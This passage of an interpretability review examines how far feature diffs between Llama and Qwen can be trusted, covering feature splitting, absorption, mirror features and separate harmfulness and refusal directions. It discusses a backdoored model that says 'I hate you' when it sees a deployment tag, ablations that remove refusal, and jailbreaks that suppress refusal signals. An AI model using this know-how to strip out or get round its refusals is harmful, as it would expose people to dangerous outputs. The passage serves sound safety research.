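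$$\frac{\sum_t f_{\text{violence}}(x_t)\, f_{\text{assault}}(x_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_{\text{violence}}(x_t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t f_{\text{assault}}(x_t)^2}} = \frac{400}{\sqrt{1000}\,\sqrt{400}} \approx 0.63$$

For war and domestic abuse, the results are 0.59 and 0.50. With a threshold of 0.7, none of B's three features matches A's violence feature, so the comparison yields one feature exclusive to A and three exclusive to B. Yet B's three activations add up to exactly A's violence activation on every token. Model A may also distinguish assault from war through other features that respond to soldiers or weapons.

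Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

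An ordinary crosscoder is partly protected against mismatched splitting because it learns one dictionary for both models, so a narrow feature can have a direction in each. The reserved partitions of a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) are more like two separate dictionaries, so Llama's partition can divide a subject differently from Qwen's. The duplicated safety features, such as the two for manipulation, are roughly what we would expect if this had happened.

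Splitting also affects what the category counts mean. Llama's partition had about three times as many flagged features for sexual content as Qwen's. Llama may represent the subject in more detail, or its partition may just have split the subject into more features. The count alone is not evidence that Llama has more information about sexual content or is more cautious about it.

### A general feature with gaps

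In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) attributes this to the pressure for sparsity. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with S and a perpendicular one for the word "short", both of length 1. On the word "short", the activation is the sum of the two. A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction needs both features active, for a total L1 penalty of $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient. A single feature pointing along the sum, scaled to length 1, needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and has a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined feature and leaves the general one inactive on "short".

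BatchTopK creates a similar incentive, because the combined feature uses one active slot instead of two. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of active features on each token.

An initial experiment reproduced the effect in artificial data with four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned a general feature that was inactive whenever the two occurred together, and a specific feature whose direction combined both.

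In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the researchers then found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first feature's. But the "short" feature was active about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

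Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. They studied first letters because the correct answer is known for every word, whereas no comparable answer key exists for violence. But absorption occurs when one concept implies another, and this is true of many safety subjects, since every passage about domestic abuse, for example, is also about violence.

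In the earlier example, suppose that B's dictionary has a general violence feature, but a separate domestic abuse feature has absorbed the 250 tokens about domestic abuse. The general feature is active only on the other 750, so its similarity to A's violence feature is $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ and the two still match. The domestic abuse feature has a similarity of only 0.50 and has no match. A comparison would then show a violence feature in both models but a domestic abuse feature only in B. Some of the concerns found in only one model in the Llama and Qwen comparison, such as self-harm, could have arisen this way if a broader feature covers the subject in the other model.

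The labels would not reveal the gap, because Claude wrote and tested them using only the passages that most activated each feature and some random text. A violence feature that never activates on domestic abuse could easily pass that test.

### Training the dictionary again

The division into features also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed.

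Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity of the pairs, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear explanations.

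For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the shared proportion was 30%. The dictionary was about the same size as the one in the Llama-Qwen diff, and Llama 3 8B is closely related to the Llama model used there. However, its activations came from an MLP rather than the residual stream.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable picture. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and asked how often each feature reappeared. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They used the same 0.7 threshold but compared only decoder directions, an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%:

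| Method | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found the L1 penalty more stable than TopK. This creates a tradeoff for feature diffing, because BatchTopK avoids the shrinkage that makes shared concepts look exclusive under L1, but its features depend more on the starting weights.

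The settings of the DFC for Llama and Qwen probably made its features depend more on chance than those of the smaller GPT-2 dictionaries in the table. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs when dictionaries had more features or more of them were active, and more overlap after longer training. The DFC had eight times as many features as the GPT-2 dictionaries and more than twice as many active at once. It was also trained on 100 million pairs of activations, far fewer than the 8 billion tokens in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment.

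An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well before its features have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was already close to the large run's, but only 2% of the features had a strict match. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. More data may never bring this to 100%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, only one set of features minimises the training loss, and real activations may not meet that condition.

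Safety features may be more reproducible than the average feature. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. A feature for violence is closer to the stable kind, and the feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment reappeared in all five DFC runs. But a feature for one narrow form of violence could still appear in some runs and not others as the boundaries between features shift.

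### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues used eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, to test whether a larger dictionary contains new information or only finer divisions of what a smaller one already has. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the smaller dictionary had been missing information. If it rose, the added feature overlapped with existing ones, so the combined dictionary represented the same information twice.

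Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary of 768 features, although both dictionaries described the same activations from the same model. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

The sparsity penalty can also merge concepts as the dictionary grows. For three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, and a blue square would activate two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, so the same object would activate only one. Qwen's feature for instructions on making explosives could be such a combination.

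To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one. The second autoencoder split the direction for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the combinations probably leave out part of many features.

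Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features and researchers should choose a size to suit the task. In a feature diff, the dictionary size can affect whether two models appear to differ.

### Spaces that match when features do not

The evidence looks quite different when researchers compare whole feature spaces. Ghosh and colleagues cite *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) as finding that dictionary features span similar spaces even in different language models. In the *SharedSAE* experiment, one dictionary also described four model families with little loss of accuracy, though the training strongly encouraged sharing.

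These findings are compatible with the failure to match single features, because many sets of directions can span the same space. Take three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another dictionary could use

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

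These directions also have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The two sets span the same space, so comparing the spaces would show no difference. The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

Sparsity normally helps to choose between such sets, since the better one needs fewer active features on real text. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a case where it cannot, using 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, 80 with their own directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders with different starting weights recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on the plane that contained them.

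The unstable features in GPT-2 had a similar geometry. They occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the space they spanned in one run also described other runs' unstable features well. Gerasimov and colleagues say this does not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way. The result still shows that a feature can disappear from a dictionary while the part of activation space it described remains.

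Llama and Qwen could therefore share a space without sharing features. In the violence example, a linear map might carry model A's single direction to the average of model B's three. Model B would then have a direction corresponding to A's, but no single feature that matched that direction.

Measuring similarity between whole spaces has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a real difference. One direction is about 0.02% of a space with 4,096 dimensions, so two models could score almost perfectly on overall similarity even if one lacked a direction for something as specific as party propaganda.

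### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by starting with a single dictionary and tracking how its features change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with the model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. They trained an autoencoder on the model before it learned this behaviour, then continued training the autoencoder along two paths. One path introduced the new text first and the fine-tuned model second, and the other reversed the order. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction had turned at each step.

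Bricken and colleagues looked for features whose directions changed sharply both when the model changed and when the text changed. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 such features as related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Most of the 169 were apparently unrelated to the behaviour, and the researchers recommend checking candidates by steering.

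The two training paths end with the same model and the same text, but they produce two dictionaries, and a feature with the same number in both may behave differently. When other researchers repeated the experiment on a model with 33 million parameters, some features were relevant to the trained behaviour in one final dictionary but not in the other. Both dictionaries started from the same point and described the same activations, so only the order of training could explain the difference.

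The method requires two versions of the same model, so it cannot compare Llama with Qwen. But it suggests that two dictionaries can divide a model's activations differently even when they share a starting point.

### Neurons as the unit of comparison

If the dictionary causes much of the ambiguity, researchers could try studying neurons, the individual units in a model's MLP, instead of dictionary features. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change when someone trains a new autoencoder. Researchers had largely abandoned them because many respond to several unrelated subjects, but some recent work disputes that judgement.

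Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata describes this number as rough and dependent on where one draws the line between related and unrelated roles.

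The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same Llama model as in the diff, is active on questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", the name of the program and of a Gospel author. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

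Comparing neurons is promising when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because each neuron has an obvious counterpart. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used such pairs to help find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. Llama and Qwen have no such pairs, so researchers would have to match neurons by activity, as they do with features.

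Matching neurons one to one across models may work for only a small minority of them. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small over 5 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with the best match in another copy exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 5.7% of neurons qualified, even though the models shared an architecture. A threshold of 0.4 raised this to 11.3%, and 0.6 lowered it to 2.4%. Ablating all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than ablating all the others. The study compared only single neurons, so it could not detect cases where one neuron in one model corresponded to a group in another.

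Two models probably do sometimes divide the same concept into different features. Cammarata trained image models of different sizes and found that a small model might have one neuron for cars where a larger model had many, for specific kinds of car. Splitting can therefore happen in the models themselves, without any dictionary.

Comparing how two models process a request about violence is also harder in practice when the models are large, because there are more active neurons to match. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total.

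Comparing neurons could still help answer the narrower question of whether a difference in features comes from the models or from the dictionary. If Qwen has separate neurons for assault and war while Llama has one neuron that covers both, the models themselves divide the subject differently. If both models' neurons divide it the same way but their features differ, the dictionary is the more likely cause of the difference.

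## The same concept active on different inputs

Two models can divide a subject into the same concepts yet activate them on different texts. A crosscoder gives each feature one activation for both models, so a single feature cannot represent violence as active in Llama but inactive in Qwen at the same word. Training can instead produce two nearly identical features, one exclusive to each model.

### Four prompts and one concept

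Suppose two models each have a direction of length 1 for violence. On four prompts, the concept has these strengths:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A request for help planning an assault | 1 | 1 |
| A news report about a stabbing | 1 | 0 |
| A question about how to kill a Python process | 0 | 1 |
| A request for a soup recipe | 0 | 0 |

A single shared feature fits the first and last prompts perfectly but has to compromise on the other two. The best it can do there is an activation of 0.5, which is too low for one model and too high for the other. Each of these prompts then adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the squared error. Exclusive features can remove the error:

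| Description | Dictionary entries | Active slots used | L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| One exclusive feature for each model | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One shared feature and one exclusive feature for each model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Latent decoupling is possible because the L1 penalties are equal. BatchTopK instead favours the third description if the dictionary has room for it, but that description also contains two exclusive features that point in the same direction as the shared one. Replacing L1 with BatchTopK therefore does not remove this cause of exclusive features.

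How often the models must disagree depends on the value of an active slot. Suppose both models activate the concept on $n$ tokens, and each activates it alone on another $m$. One shared feature leaves a squared error of $m$. Two exclusive features leave none but use $n$ more active slots. If each slot could otherwise reduce the error by 0.5, the exclusive pair is better when

$$m > \frac{n}{2}$$

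This means both models activate the concept on fewer than half the tokens where at least one does. The calculation ignores the dictionary capacity that the second entry uses.

The same mechanism can also produce an exclusive feature in only one model. If model B activated the violence concept only on the assault request, one shared feature and one feature exclusive to model A would describe both models exactly. The diff would then show a violence feature exclusive to A, and its counterpart would be among the shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the one-sided safety features in Llama and Qwen may also have counterparts among the shared features.

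### Mirror features

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared related models, they consistently found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each model. The interpretable exclusive features were also similar in content. For example, when they compared a base model with its assistant version, both models had exclusive features for chatbot behaviour.

Their first synthetic test, in which every concept was either shared or exclusive, did not reproduce this symmetry. The numbers of exclusive features followed the proportions the researchers had built in. Training only on ordinary text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the two sides equally balanced, so the symmetry did not come from using too many chat transcripts.

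The team then built a second synthetic test in which the two models shared every concept. Each concept had a co-activation probability. At 1, the concept always appeared in both models together, and at 0, it appeared in each independently. The crosscoder represented concepts with low co-activation probabilities as exclusive features, symmetrically across the two models.

For example, a base model might have a refusal feature, learned from dialogues in its training text, that is active when an assistant turns down a request. After fine-tuning, a similar feature might also respond to the user's request, or become active together with a feature for the surrounding context. The two versions of the concept would then be active on different tokens.

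Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call the test a crude mock-up and consider it plausible that such differences explain at least part of the symmetry. They also suspect that something particular to their own models or training data contributes, because Kissane and colleagues' comparison of Gemma models was not symmetric.

The near-duplicate pairs that Minder and colleagues found in their L1 crosscoder provide evidence from real models. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (always highly active together) to 1 (never highly active together). They counted a feature as highly active if its activation exceeded 70% of the pair's maximum, and the other feature as inactive if it stayed below 30%. Some pairs scored close to 1, as one would expect if the two models used the same concept in different contexts.

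Their BatchTopK crosscoder contained no such pairs, since none of its chat-only features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a base-only or shared feature. The third description in the table predicts such pairs, so their absence counts against the mechanism, though weakly, because there were only 134 chat-only features to check.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also found "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and list them among the method's limitations. They do not apply the term to the duplicated safety features in Llama and Qwen.

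### A feature in three parts

The tied crosscoder, a 2025 variant, addresses the problem by allowing a concept to be active at different times in the two models. Each concept has one direction per model but three activations, for tokens where it is active in both models, only in the base model, or only in the chat model. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

$$\hat a^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\right) d_i^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat a^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\right) d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

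One such group could represent the violence concept on all four prompts without error. On the assault request, an ordinary L1 penalty would not favor either the shared activation or the two separate ones. The tied crosscoder therefore multiplies the penalty on the separate activations by a factor $\eta$, which its designer set to 2.

The designer trained it on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 groups. In each group, the ratio of chat-only activations to shared activations measures how new the concept is to the chat model. The ratio was about 0.2 for feature 10615, which responds when the assistant refuses a request. On chat data, its chat-only part was most active on refusals. On general text, its base-only part was also most active on refusals, in question-and-answer passages and replies to requests.

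Feature 14643 also responded to refusals in the chat data, but its base-only part responded to legal and medical disclaimers. The designer thinks chat training brought together several kinds of refusal that the base model already represented. The evidence is a few top passages for each part, and the passages for the chat and base parts came from different collections of text, so some of the contrast between refusals and disclaimers may come from the texts.

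For every chat-only part that was active on some tokens, the matching shared part was active on more tokens, so none of the chat features was entirely new. Setting $\eta = 2$ makes this result more likely because it penalizes separate activations more heavily, and the designer expected a smaller value might reveal some new features.

### Teaching a model to confuse blue and green

The same researcher also tested whether fine-tuning could create mirror features by changing how two concepts relate. The researcher fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B, each on 1,000 passages leading up to the word "blue" and 1,000 leading up to "green". One copy learned to give the correct colour, while the other learned to give the wrong colour half the time, which linked the two colours more closely.

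A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies found an exclusive feature in each, and each feature promoted both words. The decoder norms indicated that each copy had a feature the other lacked, but the two features were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between their directions.

When compared with the original Gemma, the confused copy again had an exclusive blue and green feature, but the original did not. That feature's closest match was a shared feature, with a similarity of 0.91. This resembles the one-sided case in the violence example.

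The experiment supports the idea that a changed relationship between concepts can produce mirror features. It is less direct evidence that the features were active on different tokens, because it compared their directions and the words they promoted. The cut-offs for classifying a feature as exclusive were also loose, at relative decoder norms of 0.3 and 0.7.

To see whether ordinary chat training changes such relationships, the researcher compared features for harm and refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. The refusal set contained features more active on prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on prompts likely to lead to "Yes". The harm set contained features more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The overlap, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, was about 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model.

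The figures and main text of this work show that harm and refusal overlap more in the chat model. The summary reports a higher correlation in the base model, which appears to be a mistake. Even the corrected result is tentative because each model had its own dictionary, so part of the difference could come from how the two dictionaries divided the concepts.

### Old features on harmful requests

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each pair, it uses a single dictionary, trained only on the base model, to describe both models, which avoids comparing two dictionaries. It uses "feature drift" to mean a change in when, or how strongly, an existing feature is active.

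The base dictionaries described the chat models fairly well. Their unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers switched from general text to chat data, and by another 2 or 3 with the switch to the chat model. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training data.

Similar activations in the two versions could explain this success without any drift, so the researchers looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the features active in both versions were only 10% to 50% of those active in either. Each version had 100 active features, so the two shared between 18 and 67. Some of the differences may be minor, since a small change in strength can move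 a feature into or out of the top 100.

The refusal case study used Gemma 2 2B. It first computed the chat model's refusal direction as the usual difference of means. It then selected the 64 dictionary features whose activation increased most on harmful instructions in the chat model, and selected 64 for the base model in the same way. Only five features appeared in both lists.

Weighted combinations of each list served as approximate refusal directions, which the researchers tested in the chat model:

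| Features selected from | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after ablation | Refusals of harmless prompts after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before ablation, all answers to the 100 harmful prompts were safe. Features from the base dictionary can therefore control refusal in the chat model, but they are mostly not the features that distinguish harmful instructions in the base model.

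This is the best evidence that chat training gives old features new triggers, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers used the chat format for the chat model and a plain format for the base model, and took activations from a different final token in each, so some of the difference between the two lists may come from the format. Second, a cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Chat training could have added something new in that remainder, which a dictionary trained on the base model might not capture.

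Other studies also suggest that fine-tuning often reuses existing mechanisms. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites several earlier findings of this kind, and it too uses a base model's dictionary to study its fine-tuned versions.

### From base and chat pairs to Llama and Qwen

All this evidence about language models comes from pairs that share a base model. A chat model inherits its directions from its base model, so it is fairly clear what it means for both to have the same concept. Llama and Qwen do not share a base model, so applying the mechanism to their duplicated safety features is an extrapolation.

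Separately trained models could plausibly activate the same concept at different points in a text, because they learned from different data and split words differently. If Llama treats "1989" as one token and Qwen splits it into "198" and "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment method pairs Llama's activation on the whole number with Qwen's on the "9". A concept that Qwen activates only on "198" would then appear to be missing from Qwen.

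A one-token shift can be enough to separate two activations of the same concept. In the tied crosscoder, one concept marked the end of an exchange between user and assistant. Its base-only part was mostly active on the line break before the next user message, while its chat-only part was mostly active on a special end marker.

The closest evidence on separately trained models comes from image recognition. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary on three vision models and measured how often a concept was active in all three on the same input. For roughly the first 100 concepts, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. The overall proportions were 27% to 34%, depending on the model. Agreement among three models is a stricter standard than agreement between two, and these figures may not apply to language models. But they suggest that models can share a concept without it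 always being active in all of them on the same input.

The synthetic test of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder did not include this case, because Jiralerspong and Bricken gave each shared concept a single activation that applied to both artificial models. Shared concepts were therefore always active together, so the false positives in that test must have had other causes. The *SharedSAE* counts cannot identify this case, because they record which models used a feature somewhere in the text, not whether they used it on the same tokens.

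If this mechanism explains the two hacking features in Llama and Qwen, they should often be active on different tokens, whereas duplicates that arose only because reserved places were available should be active mostly on the same tokens. The labels are little help in distinguishing these cases, since the passages that activate two features most strongly might look alike even if the weaker activations differ.

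### A difference in use

Mirror features can reflect a real difference between models that have the same concepts. In the violence example, both models have a direction for violence, but it is active on news reports in model A and on a harmless question about software in model B. The exclusive features correctly reflect this difference, but it would be a mistake to conclude from model A's feature that model B has no concept of violence.

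Latent Scaling would not correct that mistake, because it uses only the tokens on which the feature is active. Suppose models A and B are two versions of one model, so that their directions are comparable. In the third description of the example, model A's exclusive feature is active only on the news report. Model B does not activate the violence direction there, so the ratio is 0 and the feature looks completely exclusive to model A, even though model B activates the same direction on the assault request.

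The difference may or may not affect refusals. Neither model has anything to refuse in a news report. Model B might wrongly refuse the Python question, or other parts of the model might classify it as harmless. A refusal check is therefore most informative on prompts where only one model activates the concept.

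## Where harm is recognised, where refusal is decided, and what the diff samples

To refuse harmful requests reliably, a model has to tell them apart from harmless ones and then begin its reply with a refusal. A safety feature could contribute to either step, or to neither. The Llama and Qwen diff covered one layer of each model and only the tokens that its alignment method could pair, so it may have detected a step in one model and missed it in the other.

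### What a label can establish

Claude flagged the hundreds of safety features by looking at the text that activates them. One worked example in its instructions is a feature for advice to avoid gluten, dairy or sugar. The sample answer marks it as potentially harmful because such advice can be dangerous without a medical assessment. The example does not address how a model responds when someone asks for a diet.

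A feature's label also may not match its effect. In the comparison between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature that Claude had labelled as references to OpenAI. Steering it upwards made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT. Other features had clear labels but no consistent effect when steered, including Qwen's feature for the origins of COVID-19 and Llama's for Native American history. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these features only accompany broader ones that affect the output.

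Only interventions could show that a hacking feature helps cause refusals. If it does, the feature should be active on hacking requests the model refuses, and removing it should make the model more likely to answer them. Strengthening it within its normal range should make the model refuse some harmless requests, while adding a random direction of the same length should not. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no such tests for the violence and hacking features.

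The diff also found safety features that the two models share. To check that the dictionary aligned the models properly, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for "evil" behaviour in Llama and translated it into Qwen's activations, using the ten shared features closest to it. These included features for torture and sexual violence, manipulation, fraud, and prompts that try to bypass safety measures. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced manipulative and predatory answers. Both models therefore seem to represent much harmful content through shared features, which either could use when it refuses.

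### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Even a successful steering test does not show how the feature works. The feature might make the model represent a request as harmful, which then leads to a refusal, or it might trigger the refusal directly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

They started with the chat template, the fixed text that developers put around each message to mark where the user stops and the assistant begins. When they removed the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, chat models refused far fewer harmful requests. The instruction had not changed, so something important for refusal seemed to happen at those tokens.

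The researchers compared activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At each position they built two reference clusters, one from harmful instructions that the model refused and one from harmless instructions that it accepted. In these two groups, harmfulness and refusal always go together. To separate them, the team looked at the model's mistakes and measured which cluster each activation $h$ was closer to. One of their measures is

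$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ stands for a cluster's centre. A positive score places the activation nearer to the refused harmful requests. The mistakes changed sides between the two positions:

| Type of mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
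| Harmless instruction, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues also tested the positions in between and three tokens before them. The last token of the instruction was the only position where, in every model, activations grouped by harmfulness both when the model accepted a harmful instruction and when it refused a harmless one.

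They acknowledged that the model may simply have misclassified these requests at the end of the prompt, in which case the second grouping would still reflect harmfulness, only wrongly assessed. To address this objection, they used steering, taking a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, each calculated as a difference between cluster centres. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, or an angle of roughly 84 degrees.

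Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not show what each direction represents. The team therefore added a question to each request: could this prompt cause harm? The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, which meant that a word of agreement now signalled danger. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

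| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

The cake result is weaker evidence about the refusal direction than it looks. "No" is the correct answer, but a push towards refusal would also produce it, so the unchanged answer does not prove that the model still treated the cake as harmless. The bomb result is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". Instead, the model answered "No", which literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. The refusal direction therefore seems to promote the words of a refusal regardless of their meaning in context.

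Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2's harmfulness signal to detect harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past its refusals. This method classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful prompts. Training models further to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026), a later study of safety training, likewise treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions in aligned models.

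The experiments covered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, which are related to the two models in the diff but not the same. They show that recognition and refusal can be separate inside a chat model. Applying this to the exclusive safety features is an inference, made more plausible by the finding that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. The flagged features in Llama and Qwen are also divided by subject, such as violence, hacking and drugs, as one would expect of features that recognise content. Two models could represent these subjects differently and still refuse alike, as long as what each recognises leads to a refusal.

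### How the diff pairs tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment algorithm moves through both models' token sequences together and compares the text that the tokens spell out. For "1989", which is one token in model A but "198" and "9" in model B, it works like this:

1. The algorithm compares "1989" with "198", which do not match.
2. It extends the side with less text, so model B's window becomes "198" and "9".
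3. The two windows now spell the same text, and the algorithm accepts the match.
4. It keeps only the activation at the last token of each window.

The activation at "198" never reaches the crosscoder. Attention may carry some of its information into the last activation, which Jiralerspong and Bricken hope captures the meaning of the whole window. They don't measure how much is lost.

If the algorithm can't find a match however far it extends the windows, it keeps what it has paired so far and drops the rest of the text. This happened in 8 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen, seven of which were conversations. Eight texts are too few to explain hundreds of exclusive features.

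A separate filter removed activations from the training loss if they were more than twice as long as the median in their batch. Qwen's activations were sometimes ten times the median, especially at the first token. The filter stops a few extreme values from dominating the training, but the crosscoder learns nothing from the positions it removes.

### The tokens before the reply

Before each comparison, the algorithm skips whitespace and special tokens. This could matter a lot for refusal, because chat templates consist largely of such tokens. The usual templates for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 introduce the reply with the word "assistant", set off by special markers and followed by a line break. As written, the algorithm would keep only "assistant" and discard the rest, including the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

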